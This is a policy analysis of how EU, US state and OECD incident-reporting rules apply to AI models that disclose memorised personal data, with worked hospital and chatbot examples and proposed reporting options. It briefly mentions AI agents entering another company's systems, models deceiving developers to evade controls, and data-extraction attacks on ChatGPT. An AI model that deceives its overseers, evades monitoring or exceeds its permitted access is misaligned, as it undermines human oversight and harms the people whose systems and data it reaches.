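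| South Korea (2023 rules) | Leak of personal information | Any personal information | No general exclusion | Individuals: none. Authorities: depends on scale, type of data or cause | 72 hours | Probably, to the woman only | Yes, to the patient and the authorities |

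## Do AI incident-reporting laws cover memorised personal data?

The newer AI laws cover few disclosures of memorised personal data. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires reports of some violations of fundamental rights. But the European Commission wants to limit the requirement to large-scale violations, and the EU has in effect postponed the main reporting duty until December 2027. The American state laws focus on catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries.

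The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. A tool that only drafts letters, as in example C, would probably not be high-risk. Suppose the hospital also uses its fine-tuned model in a system that sorts emergency patients by urgency, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The system prints a take-home summary for one patient and includes another patient's name and diagnosis in it.

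### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), calls an AI incident or malfunction a "serious incident" if it causes, directly or indirectly, at least one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
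- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's Charter makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, so the hospital's duty to keep patients' notes secure is an obligation of this kind. Read literally, the definition covers a single leaked diagnosis if the leak infringed that duty.

This test is easier to meet than the GDPR's in one respect, because it does not require a breach of security. Under the draft guidance, a system malfunctions when any of its functions does not perform as intended, and "unexpected system behaviour" is one example. A summary that contains the wrong patient's diagnosis fits that description.

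In another respect the AI Act's test is harder to meet, because it requires an infringement. The GDPR's duty to notify depends on what happened to the data, regardless of whether the controller was at fault. If the hospital had tested its model thoroughly and an unforeseeable technique still extracted a note, it might have to notify the data protection authority of a breach but have no serious incident to report under the AI Act.

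The GDPR and the draft guidance also treat attacks differently. An extraction attack is the clearest example of a breach under the GDPR. Under the draft guidance, an incident counts only if people were using the system for its intended purpose or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The printed summary easily qualifies. An attack with a well-known type of jailbreak probably does too, but the hospital could argue that a completely new one was not foreseeable.

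A disclosure could also meet the definition by harming someone's health. The draft includes serious psychological illness that prevents someone from carrying out significant life activities, even when the cause is indirect. If the patient became severely depressed after neighbours learned of the diagnosis, the hospital might have to report the incident even though only one person was affected. But the hospital would first have to find out about the illness, which could develop long after the disclosure.

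### How the Commission would narrow the definition

The European Commission proposes that providers report only those infringements of fundamental rights that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". It argues that the reporting duty concerns serious incidents, and that without this threshold the authorities would receive reports that need no action.

The Act's wording gives some reason to doubt this interpretation. The other three categories include the word "serious", but the one on fundamental rights does not. "Large scale" is also a different test from seriousness, since revealing one person's HIV status can be very serious for that person. But if every infringement counted, a provider might have to report each wrongly disclosed email address, which would be a strange result for a rule about serious incidents.

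The draft guidance does not specify how many people an incident must affect to count as large-scale. Its main examples are a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender, a credit system that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people from some groups. In all three, the system repeatedly harms a group. Repeating one patient's note would almost certainly not count as large-scale, but repeating notes about several hundred patients might.

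A later example in the draft does involve privacy. An insurance tool infers people's genetic predispositions from their pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums without their consent, which the Commission describes as a breach of privacy and equality rights. But the tool makes these inferences in normal operation, while a model repeats memorised notes only occasionally.

The guidance is not final. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish the draft until that September. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes account of the 2026 amendments and still lists the guidance as a draft.

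### Who reports, and how quickly

Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident happened. The hospital developed its triage system and uses it under its own name, so it is probably the provider as well as the deployer. If it had bought the system, it would have to inform the supplier immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours, and then the market surveillance authority. If the supplier did not answer within 24 hours, the hospital would take over the supplier's reporting duties.

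*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the provider must report the incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a violation that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

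The two-day limit is shorter than the GDPR's 72 hours. It might apply if a supplier sold the same triage system to hospitals across Europe and the system disclosed patients' notes in many of them. But the Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. The confidentiality of individual patients' notes does not clearly resemble any of these.

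Under Article 73, the hospital must also inform the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could make the causes harder to establish. The draft guidance mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files. If the hospital retrained its model at once to protect other patients, it could destroy the evidence of what the model had memorised. It would be safer to switch the system off, inform the authorities and keep a copy of the weights. The copy may contain patients' data, so the hospital would have to secure it.

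Some providers will report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, this generally applies when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is based on. There are exceptions, including for medical devices. A hospital that builds on another company's model would normally report to the national authority.

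### Reporting the same disclosure twice

The AI Act limits double reporting, but the limit does little to reduce it for leaks of memorised data. If other EU law already requires the provider of a listed high-risk system to make equivalent reports, the provider has to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act (Article 73(9)). A bank that has reported a failed computer system under the EU's financial rules therefore does not have to report the failure again. But a leaked diagnosis would fall within the fundamental rights category, which must still be reported. Article 73(10) sets the same limit for medical devices.

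In the draft guidance, the Commission recognises that a serious incident may also be a personal data breach under Article 33 of the GDPR, and promises to explain later how the two reporting duties fit together. It asked for examples of such overlaps when it opened its consultation (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The amended Act does not affect the GDPR, with two exceptions unrelated to incident reporting (Article 2(7)). Reporting an incident to the market surveillance authority therefore does not replace notifying the data protection authority.

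A hospital may have a third duty under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data. A model that repeats a memorised patient note to the wrong person arguably compromises confidentiality. The hospital must report only significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month later. A leak of one patient's note would rarely be significant enough, but a large leak could require the hospital to report to three authorities on three timetables.

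The information might also reach the data protection authority indirectly. A market surveillance authority that receives a report about fundamental rights must inform the national bodies that enforce those rights, and they can then ask for the documents it holds. This could help if a hospital had wrongly decided that an incident was not a personal data breach.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

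Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date. The July 2026 amendments postponed the three sections of the Act that contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of those systems' providers and deployers. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the adopted timetable, under which these sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

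Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendments do not expressly postpone it. Read literally, it has applied since August 2026. Latvijas Banka, however, gives the later dates for the reporting duty as well. This reading is more sensible, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in one of the postponed sections, so its start date is clear.

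Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the hospital starts using its triage system in November 2027, it may never have to report a leak from that system under Article 73. Retraining the model every year on new notes might not count as a significant design change, although each round could make the model memorise more patients' data. Systems intended for public authorities, probably including one built for a state-run hospital, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

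### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 already imposes a different duty on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has systemic risk. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

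This duty is relevant to example B, in which a chatbot gives out a private person's phone number. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply, but its underlying model may well fall under Article 55.

The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. The Commission refers providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The code sets these limits for a first report, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

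| Type of incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

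A disclosure of memorised data would usually belong in the last row. If the Commission applied its "large scale" test to models too, one phone number would not be enough. The extraction of training data from ChatGPT in 2023 would have come closer to meeting the test, because Nasr's team found memorised personal data in about 2,500 outputs. If the code had existed then and the incident had counted as serious, OpenAI would have had until 14 September to report it, 12 days longer than under the GDPR. But OpenAI could have argued that researchers who handled the data carefully had not significantly interfered with anybody's rights.

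The code is clearer about stolen weights. A provider must report a serious theft within five days, whether or not anyone has used the model to obtain personal data. Under the GDPR, the theft is a personal data breach only if the weights contain personal data.

Companies and regulators are unsure which incidents must be reported, even when the incidents receive far more attention than memorised data. OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but may not cover future incidents. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI submitted no formal report of another security incident, known as "RubyGems", and the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. Constantin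 (2026) reports in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the code has no deadline for reporting a third kind of event, which involved a German wiki.

The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the questions concern the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new models are harder to monitor. Uuk's summary does not mention memorised data.

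Companies may be reluctant to report an "infringement" because it sounds like a confession. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission has published a reporting template for these models and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law would not cover the hospital's system unless it was built on such a model, and even then the reporting duty would fall on the model's developer.

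Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three types: unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. A fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

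A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve certain conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Repeating a phone number or a diagnosis is not conduct of this kind, however many people it affects.

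The rule on weights therefore helps with privacy only in extreme cases. Suppose a violent man steals a frontier model, runs it without its safeguards and obtains the address of a former partner who is hiding from him. If he then finds and injures her, the developer would arguably have to report the theft. If he got the address from the public chatbot instead, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, even if he killed her, because nobody would have accessed the weights without permission.

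According to AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Lawmakers probably had weapons information in mind, but the wording would also cover a phone number on a public website. The exclusion would not apply to the patient's note, which was never public, but leaking the note still could not amount to a catastrophic risk.

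Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that anyone can report a suspected critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The reports are also unsuited to privacy breaches. According to the statutory text on CounselStack, a report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Unlike a GDPR notification, it does not have to estimate how many people's data are involved.

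New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days. This matches the GDPR's deadline, but the Act, like California's law, focuses on catastrophic harm, so a provider that discovered leaked phone numbers in its logs would have no reason to report them under it.

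Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law for large frontier developers and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028. The audits might reveal weak security around a model, but the law is unlikely to make one person's leaked data reportable.

None of these laws removes the duties in ordinary breach laws, so a Californian hospital would still have to tell the patient about the printed diagnosis.

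### The OECD's broader definitions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has definitions that fit memorised data much better. The European Commission quotes them in its draft guidance and wants the AI Act's reporting to match the OECD's approach where possible.

The OECD defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. Such harm includes violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. A "serious AI incident" requires a serious violation or a serious breach. An "AI hazard" is an event that could cause harm but has not yet.

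These categories could distinguish between situations that breach law handles awkwardly. If the hospital finds in its own tests that its model can recite patients' notes, that is a hazard. Once a stranger reads a note because the hospital failed in its duty to protect it, that is an incident. The incident may be serious if the note reveals a psychiatric diagnosis, even though it affects only one person, because the definition does not require a large scale.

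The AI Act's wording on fundamental rights resembles the OECD's definition of an ordinary incident, which does not require the breach to be serious. But the Commission's interpretation of the Act is narrower than even the OECD's definition of a serious incident.

The OECD's definitions do not require anyone to report incidents. Its common reporting framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which governments can adapt to their own laws. The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which finds incidents mainly through news coverage. The monitor could record a case like ChatGPT's false story about a Norwegian man, but it would miss a phone number that a chatbot gave to one user who told nobody.

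### The hospital's disclosure under each law

The table applies if the hospital first used its triage system after 2 December 2027, the underlying model is not one of the most capable, and the hospital failed in its duty to protect the notes.

| Rules | One patient's note read by a stranger | Several hundred patients' notes read by strangers | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Notify | Notify | 72 hours |
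| AI Act, Article 73 | Probably no report | Probably report | 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55 and the code | Does not apply | Does not apply | 15 days for the providers it covers |
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | No report | No report | 72 hours |
| OECD definitions | Incident, possibly serious | Probably a serious incident | None |

Suppose the hospital becomes aware of the larger leak at nine on Monday, 6 December 2027. Under the present GDPR rules, it would have until nine on Thursday to notify the data protection authority. It would have until 21 December to report to the market surveillance authority. The data protection authority needs to know whose notes got out and whether to warn them, while the market surveillance authority needs to know why the system printed the notes and whether other hospitals use the same system.

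The answer is less clear if the system prints one wrong note a week for a year. Each of the 52 disclosures is a separate breach under the GDPR, but none is large-scale by itself. Because they all have the same cause, the hospital could reasonably treat them as one continuing malfunction and report it under the AI Act once the total became large enough. The draft guidance does not say whether providers should add disclosures together in this way. If they should not, a model could disclose patients' notes for years without the authority responsible for AI systems receiving a report.

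## How could a reportable model disclosure be defined?

Existing rules require organisations to report individual events, such as an email sent to the wrong person or a triage system printing the wrong patient's note. Memorised data do not fit this pattern well, partly because one weakness in a chatbot can lead to hundreds of disclosures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

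The disclosures are also irregular. If a prompt produces somebody's phone number once in 1,000 tries, an engineer who runs the prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.999^100). The engineer may then dismiss a correct report.

A fix can also be misleading, because an output filter stops the disclosures but leaves the number in the model's weights. The European Commission's reporting template for AI incidents asks for an end date. Sidhu's team point out that this could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For memorised data, it could also mean the day the company replaced the model with one that had not learned the number, which may never happen.

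### Flaws, incidents and harms

People use the word "leak" for a flaw, an incident or a harm. A model has a flaw if someone can extract personal data from it. An incident occurs when someone who should not have the data receives it, and a harm occurs when a person suffers as a result. In example B, in which a chatbot gives out a private person's phone number, the flaw may date from the model's training, the incident from the day a stranger gets the number, and the harm from the first threatening call. One flaw could lead to 50 incidents and two harms, or to none.

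*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in a similar way, as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety or security. However, it defines an "incident" as something that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Separating incidents from harms is more useful here, because a stranger may have a woman's number for months before misusing it, and a warning would help her most during that time.

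The GDPR requires notification only after an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, points out that the AI Act's Article 73 applies only once there is a harm, not when someone merely compromises a system. Neither law therefore requires a company to report a flaw that nobody has exploited.

KC and colleagues argue that memorisation itself needs a legal justification, and that the risk becomes more serious as the data become accessible outside their original context. This would support duties that increase in stages, from fixing a flaw to reporting an incident to helping the affected person if there is harm.

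Authorities could solve much of the counting problem by keeping one file for each flaw and adding incidents and harms to it. Fifty disclosures caused by the same flaw would then be one file with a count of 50.

### Option 1: report every verified disclosure

The simplest rule would require providers to report every case in which they confirm that their model gave a user someone's memorised personal data. Providers would not have to judge the risk, and authorities could notice patterns across reports.

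Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, support a broad rule of this kind for AI in general. According to Sidhu's team, they want mandatory reporting of all AI incidents, including minor ones, and of near misses. Other researchers, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, argue that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total. A chatbot that gives out many people's phone numbers, one at a time, is an example.

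The rule would also cover example A, in which a chatbot correctly states a public official's birthplace. Chatbots answer such questions constantly, so the authority would receive an enormous number of useless reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that overly broad criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". It cites an estimate that handling mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though it says the benefits are probably greater.

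At the same time, the rule would miss most disclosures that nobody notices. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a harm reaches a public database only if someone detects it, recognises that AI was responsible, records it and reports it. Reports to an authority depend on similar steps. A provider that searched its logs carefully would report more disclosures than a careless competitor, so it might look worse.

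### Option 2: report only above a threshold

Two European regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, favour limiting notification to high-risk breaches, which they think would greatly reduce paperwork without weakening people's protection. Inside Privacy's *EU regulators issue opinion on revisions of GDPR and other data laws* notes that they oppose giving the Commission the power to revise the criteria for judging high risk. Those criteria could settle how companies should treat memorised data.

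Technology companies also use thresholds, but only to decide which reports from security researchers deserve a fix or a reward. Microsoft rates the reconstruction of confidential training data as "Important", its second-highest level, and the reconstruction of public data as "Low". Google (2023) accepted reports of attacks that extracted sensitive, non-public training data and excluded those that extracted public data. SecurityWeek reports that Google's newer AI programme also covers leaks of sensitive information, but not jailbreaks.

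On these scales, a patient's note (example C) is serious and a birthplace is trivial. The phone number in example B would also rank low, because it came from a public web page, however obscure. A fairer test would be how easily a stranger could have found the number without the model. Microsoft's description of an attack includes this idea, since the attacker obtains a copy of a record that they could not have obtained without access to the model.

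A threshold based only on the number of people would miss a single patient's diagnosis, while one based only on high risk would miss a chatbot that gives out hundreds of ordinary phone numbers. A rule could therefore require a report if either of these conditions is met:

- the disclosure is likely to create a high risk for at least one person
- the same flaw has probably disclosed private details of at least 500 people within a year

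The figure of 500 comes from HIPAA, which uses it as the threshold for faster reporting to the government. The word "probably" matters because a provider could rarely confirm 500 separate disclosures. It would have to estimate the total from its tests and from how often users ask similar questions, and then estimate how many different people the disclosures involve, since the model may repeat some numbers often.

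The California report recommends starting with a narrow definition and widening it as evidence accumulates. It points out that California has amended its breach notification law several times to cover more kinds of data. The disadvantage is that people like the woman in example B might wait years for protection.

### Option 3: report flaws through coordinated disclosure

In software security, a researcher who finds a weakness usually tells the company privately, allows time for a fix and publishes the details later. FLARE-AI is an online reporting system that applies this approach to AI. It builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and other researchers for disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI.

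The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess even as evidence. Only six fields are required. The researcher can then send the same report to several AI developers, security agencies and incident databases.

This could be especially useful for memorised data, because many developers train their models on the same web pages. If one chatbot has memorised the number on the club's membership list, others may have too. Longpre's team surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

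OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, the OECD and the security organisations CERT and MITRE helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of them have committed to receiving its reports. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) also recommends a shared system, in which a developer such as Meta could subscribe to all reports about one of its models. But supporting a voluntary system is different from accepting a legal duty, and Longpre's team say FLARE-AI is not currently designed for reporting to regulators.

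Many companies are also poorly prepared to receive such reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Few policies mentioned data leakage from models. Four accepted reports about it and two rejected them. Some companies exclude AI problems that they cannot reproduce consistently or fix directly. Either exclusion could rule out a report about a phone number that appears once in 1,000 tries and the company does not know how to remove.

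Coordinated disclosure would not cover example A, because stating an official's birthplace violates no policy. It could catch example B before any stranger received the number, but only if a researcher happened to test for it. It would usually miss example C, because outsiders cannot test a hospital's internal model. It also does not inform the people whose data the model has memorised.

### Option 4: publish the results of extraction tests

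A provider could instead test its models regularly and publish how much personal data it extracted. These results would not depend on anybody noticing a disclosure or complaining about it.

Among regulators, the CNIL comes closest to supporting this. If a provider claims that its model is anonymous, the CNIL in most cases expects the provider's documentation to include the results of attacks on the model. It also calls sharing the analysis good practice. If a company claims that filters and other safeguards take its use of a non-anonymous model outside the GDPR, the CNIL recommends giving users enough documentation to check the claim.

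The California report suggests that developers could be exempt from some mandatory reports if they tested their products sufficiently before release and published a summary. This exemption would work poorly for memorised data, because tests before release cannot show who received personal data afterwards.

The results would be meaningful only if the provider described the attack, the number of queries, the kinds of data and the number of people involved, and gave results both with and without output filters. Otherwise, the provider could choose an easy test or publish a low average that hid a few patients whose data was highly exposed. An authority would therefore need to set the tests or appoint someone independent to run them.

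In example A, a badly designed test would count the official's birthplace as a leak. In example B, the woman's number might appear in the statistics, but she would not be told. The method suits example C best, because the hospital has the original notes and can search the outputs for them before staff start using the model.

| Option | A: official's birthplace | B: private phone number | C: patient's note |
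|---|---|---|---|
| Every verified disclosure | Reported unnecessarily | Reported if someone notices | Reported, even if only a trusted colleague saw it |
| Risk or scale threshold | Not reported | Reported if the woman is in danger or the flaw affects many people | Reported if an outsider read it |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Not reported | Reported if a researcher finds it | Usually missed |
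| Published test results | Should not count | Counted, but the woman is not told | Likely to be found if testing is thorough |

### What evidence would a rule need?

To investigate a disclosure, a provider needs the prompt, the output, the time and the exact version of the model. It also needs to know whether the chatbot searched the web, since the data may have come from there instead of the model. Developers told Longpre's team that they need to know how the user reached the model, for example through a website or another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave such details to an open text box.

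Automatic monitoring will not find everything. Sidhu's team cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A person whose number a chatbot has disclosed should therefore be able to report the disclosure without an account.

The provider must then check that the data are real by searching its training data and asking the person who complained. It should not ring numbers at random to check them, because this would disturb people whose details the model may have invented. A match in the training data should normally be enough for a report.

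Finally, the provider should record how many times it repeated the prompt and how often the number appeared. After a fix, a test with no disclosures shows only that the remaining rate is probably low. If n independent attempts produce no disclosure, the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 attempts without a disclosure, the model might still disclose the number once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, 100,000 similar prompts a month would produce about 100 disclosures.

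The provider should repeat the tests with its filters switched off and record whether it has removed the data or only blocked them. If someone later steals the weights, this record will show which data are still at risk.

### Keeping logs without creating a new privacy risk

Logs that help a company investigate a disclosure can themselves be exposed. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok were exposed through public links. It also reports that a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve users' conversations, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by *The New York Times*. A company therefore cannot promise that it will use its logs only to investigate disclosures.

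Removing names is not a complete solution either. Sidhu's team cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

Deleting logs quickly reduces these dangers but can destroy the evidence. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 told OpenAI 50 days after discovering the weakness. A provider that deleted all its logs after 30 days would already have lost the record of the earliest attacks. One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations after a few months but keep those connected to a reported flaw until the investigation ends.

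Reports should contain less personal data than logs do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests different levels of detail for public reports, for reproducing a problem and for court cases. Standard reports would use broad categories instead of free text, and each category would have to contain enough reports that nobody could identify an individual. A public report about example C could read "health data, one person, internal system", while the hospital kept the prompt and the note in a restricted file.

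### Protecting people who report disclosures

According to the California report, AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers who test chatbots risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and campaigners called for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish independent research in the public interest.

Some companies now make such promises. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of those that didn't. Only three of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre's survey accepted anonymous reports.

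OpenAI can agree not to sue a researcher who extracts a stranger's phone number from ChatGPT, but it cannot waive the stranger's rights under the GDPR. A legal safe harbour should therefore come with conditions. It could require researchers to test with their own or volunteers' details where possible, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, and delete any real data after the company has verified the report.

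Companies may need some protection too, because they are unlikely to look for disclosures if every discovery leads to a fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes schemes that reduce penalties for organisations that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. These schemes can exclude serious cases and bad faith. EU aviation law has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. It protects people who report honest mistakes, a principle called "just culture", and requires identifying details to be removed from reports. A similar rule for models could reduce fines for companies that report promptly, without affecting the right of people like the woman in example B to claim compensation.

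### Harms without a copied record

Some privacy harms do not involve memorised text. Mireshghallah and Li identify five kinds of privacy incident, of which regurgitation is only one. Others include working out a person's characteristics from harmless details and collecting scattered facts about someone. In one test, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name when people recover their passwords, so even this seemingly harmless fact could be misused.

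In a review of 1,322 papers on AI privacy, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats through cryptography. A regulator therefore has less research to help define and measure the other harms.

An incident rule could still cover a profile that a chatbot puts together in one conversation, such as one containing a woman's employer, running club and front door. Anyone applying the rule would have to assess everything the user learned about her together, not each fact separately. To avoid covering every biography of a politician, the rule could apply only to combinations of facts about private individuals that make stalking, fraud or similar harm more likely.

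A rule could also cover inferences. Microsoft gives the same "Important" rating to inferring a sensitive attribute from confidential training data as to reconstructing the whole record. But inferences are harder to detect in logs, because an inferred diagnosis may not match any text in the training data.

Incident rules are least suited to compositional harm, which KC's team define by three conditions: every step is lawful on its own, every step is necessary to the result, and the result breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information and has a real effect on them. In their example, someone confides something to a friend, the friend mentions it at a dinner, and another guest repeats it to the first person's employer.

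In the KC team's example of a cancer survivor whose chatbot helps to complete an insurance form, the chatbot company sees a helpful draft and the insurer sees an ordinary application. Neither has an incident to report, because neither knows how information from a conversation about cancer reached the form. Requiring both to report more would not solve this. The team instead suggest that AI systems record the context in which a person shared information and restrict its use elsewhere, so that a chatbot would not use such a conversation to fill in an insurance form.
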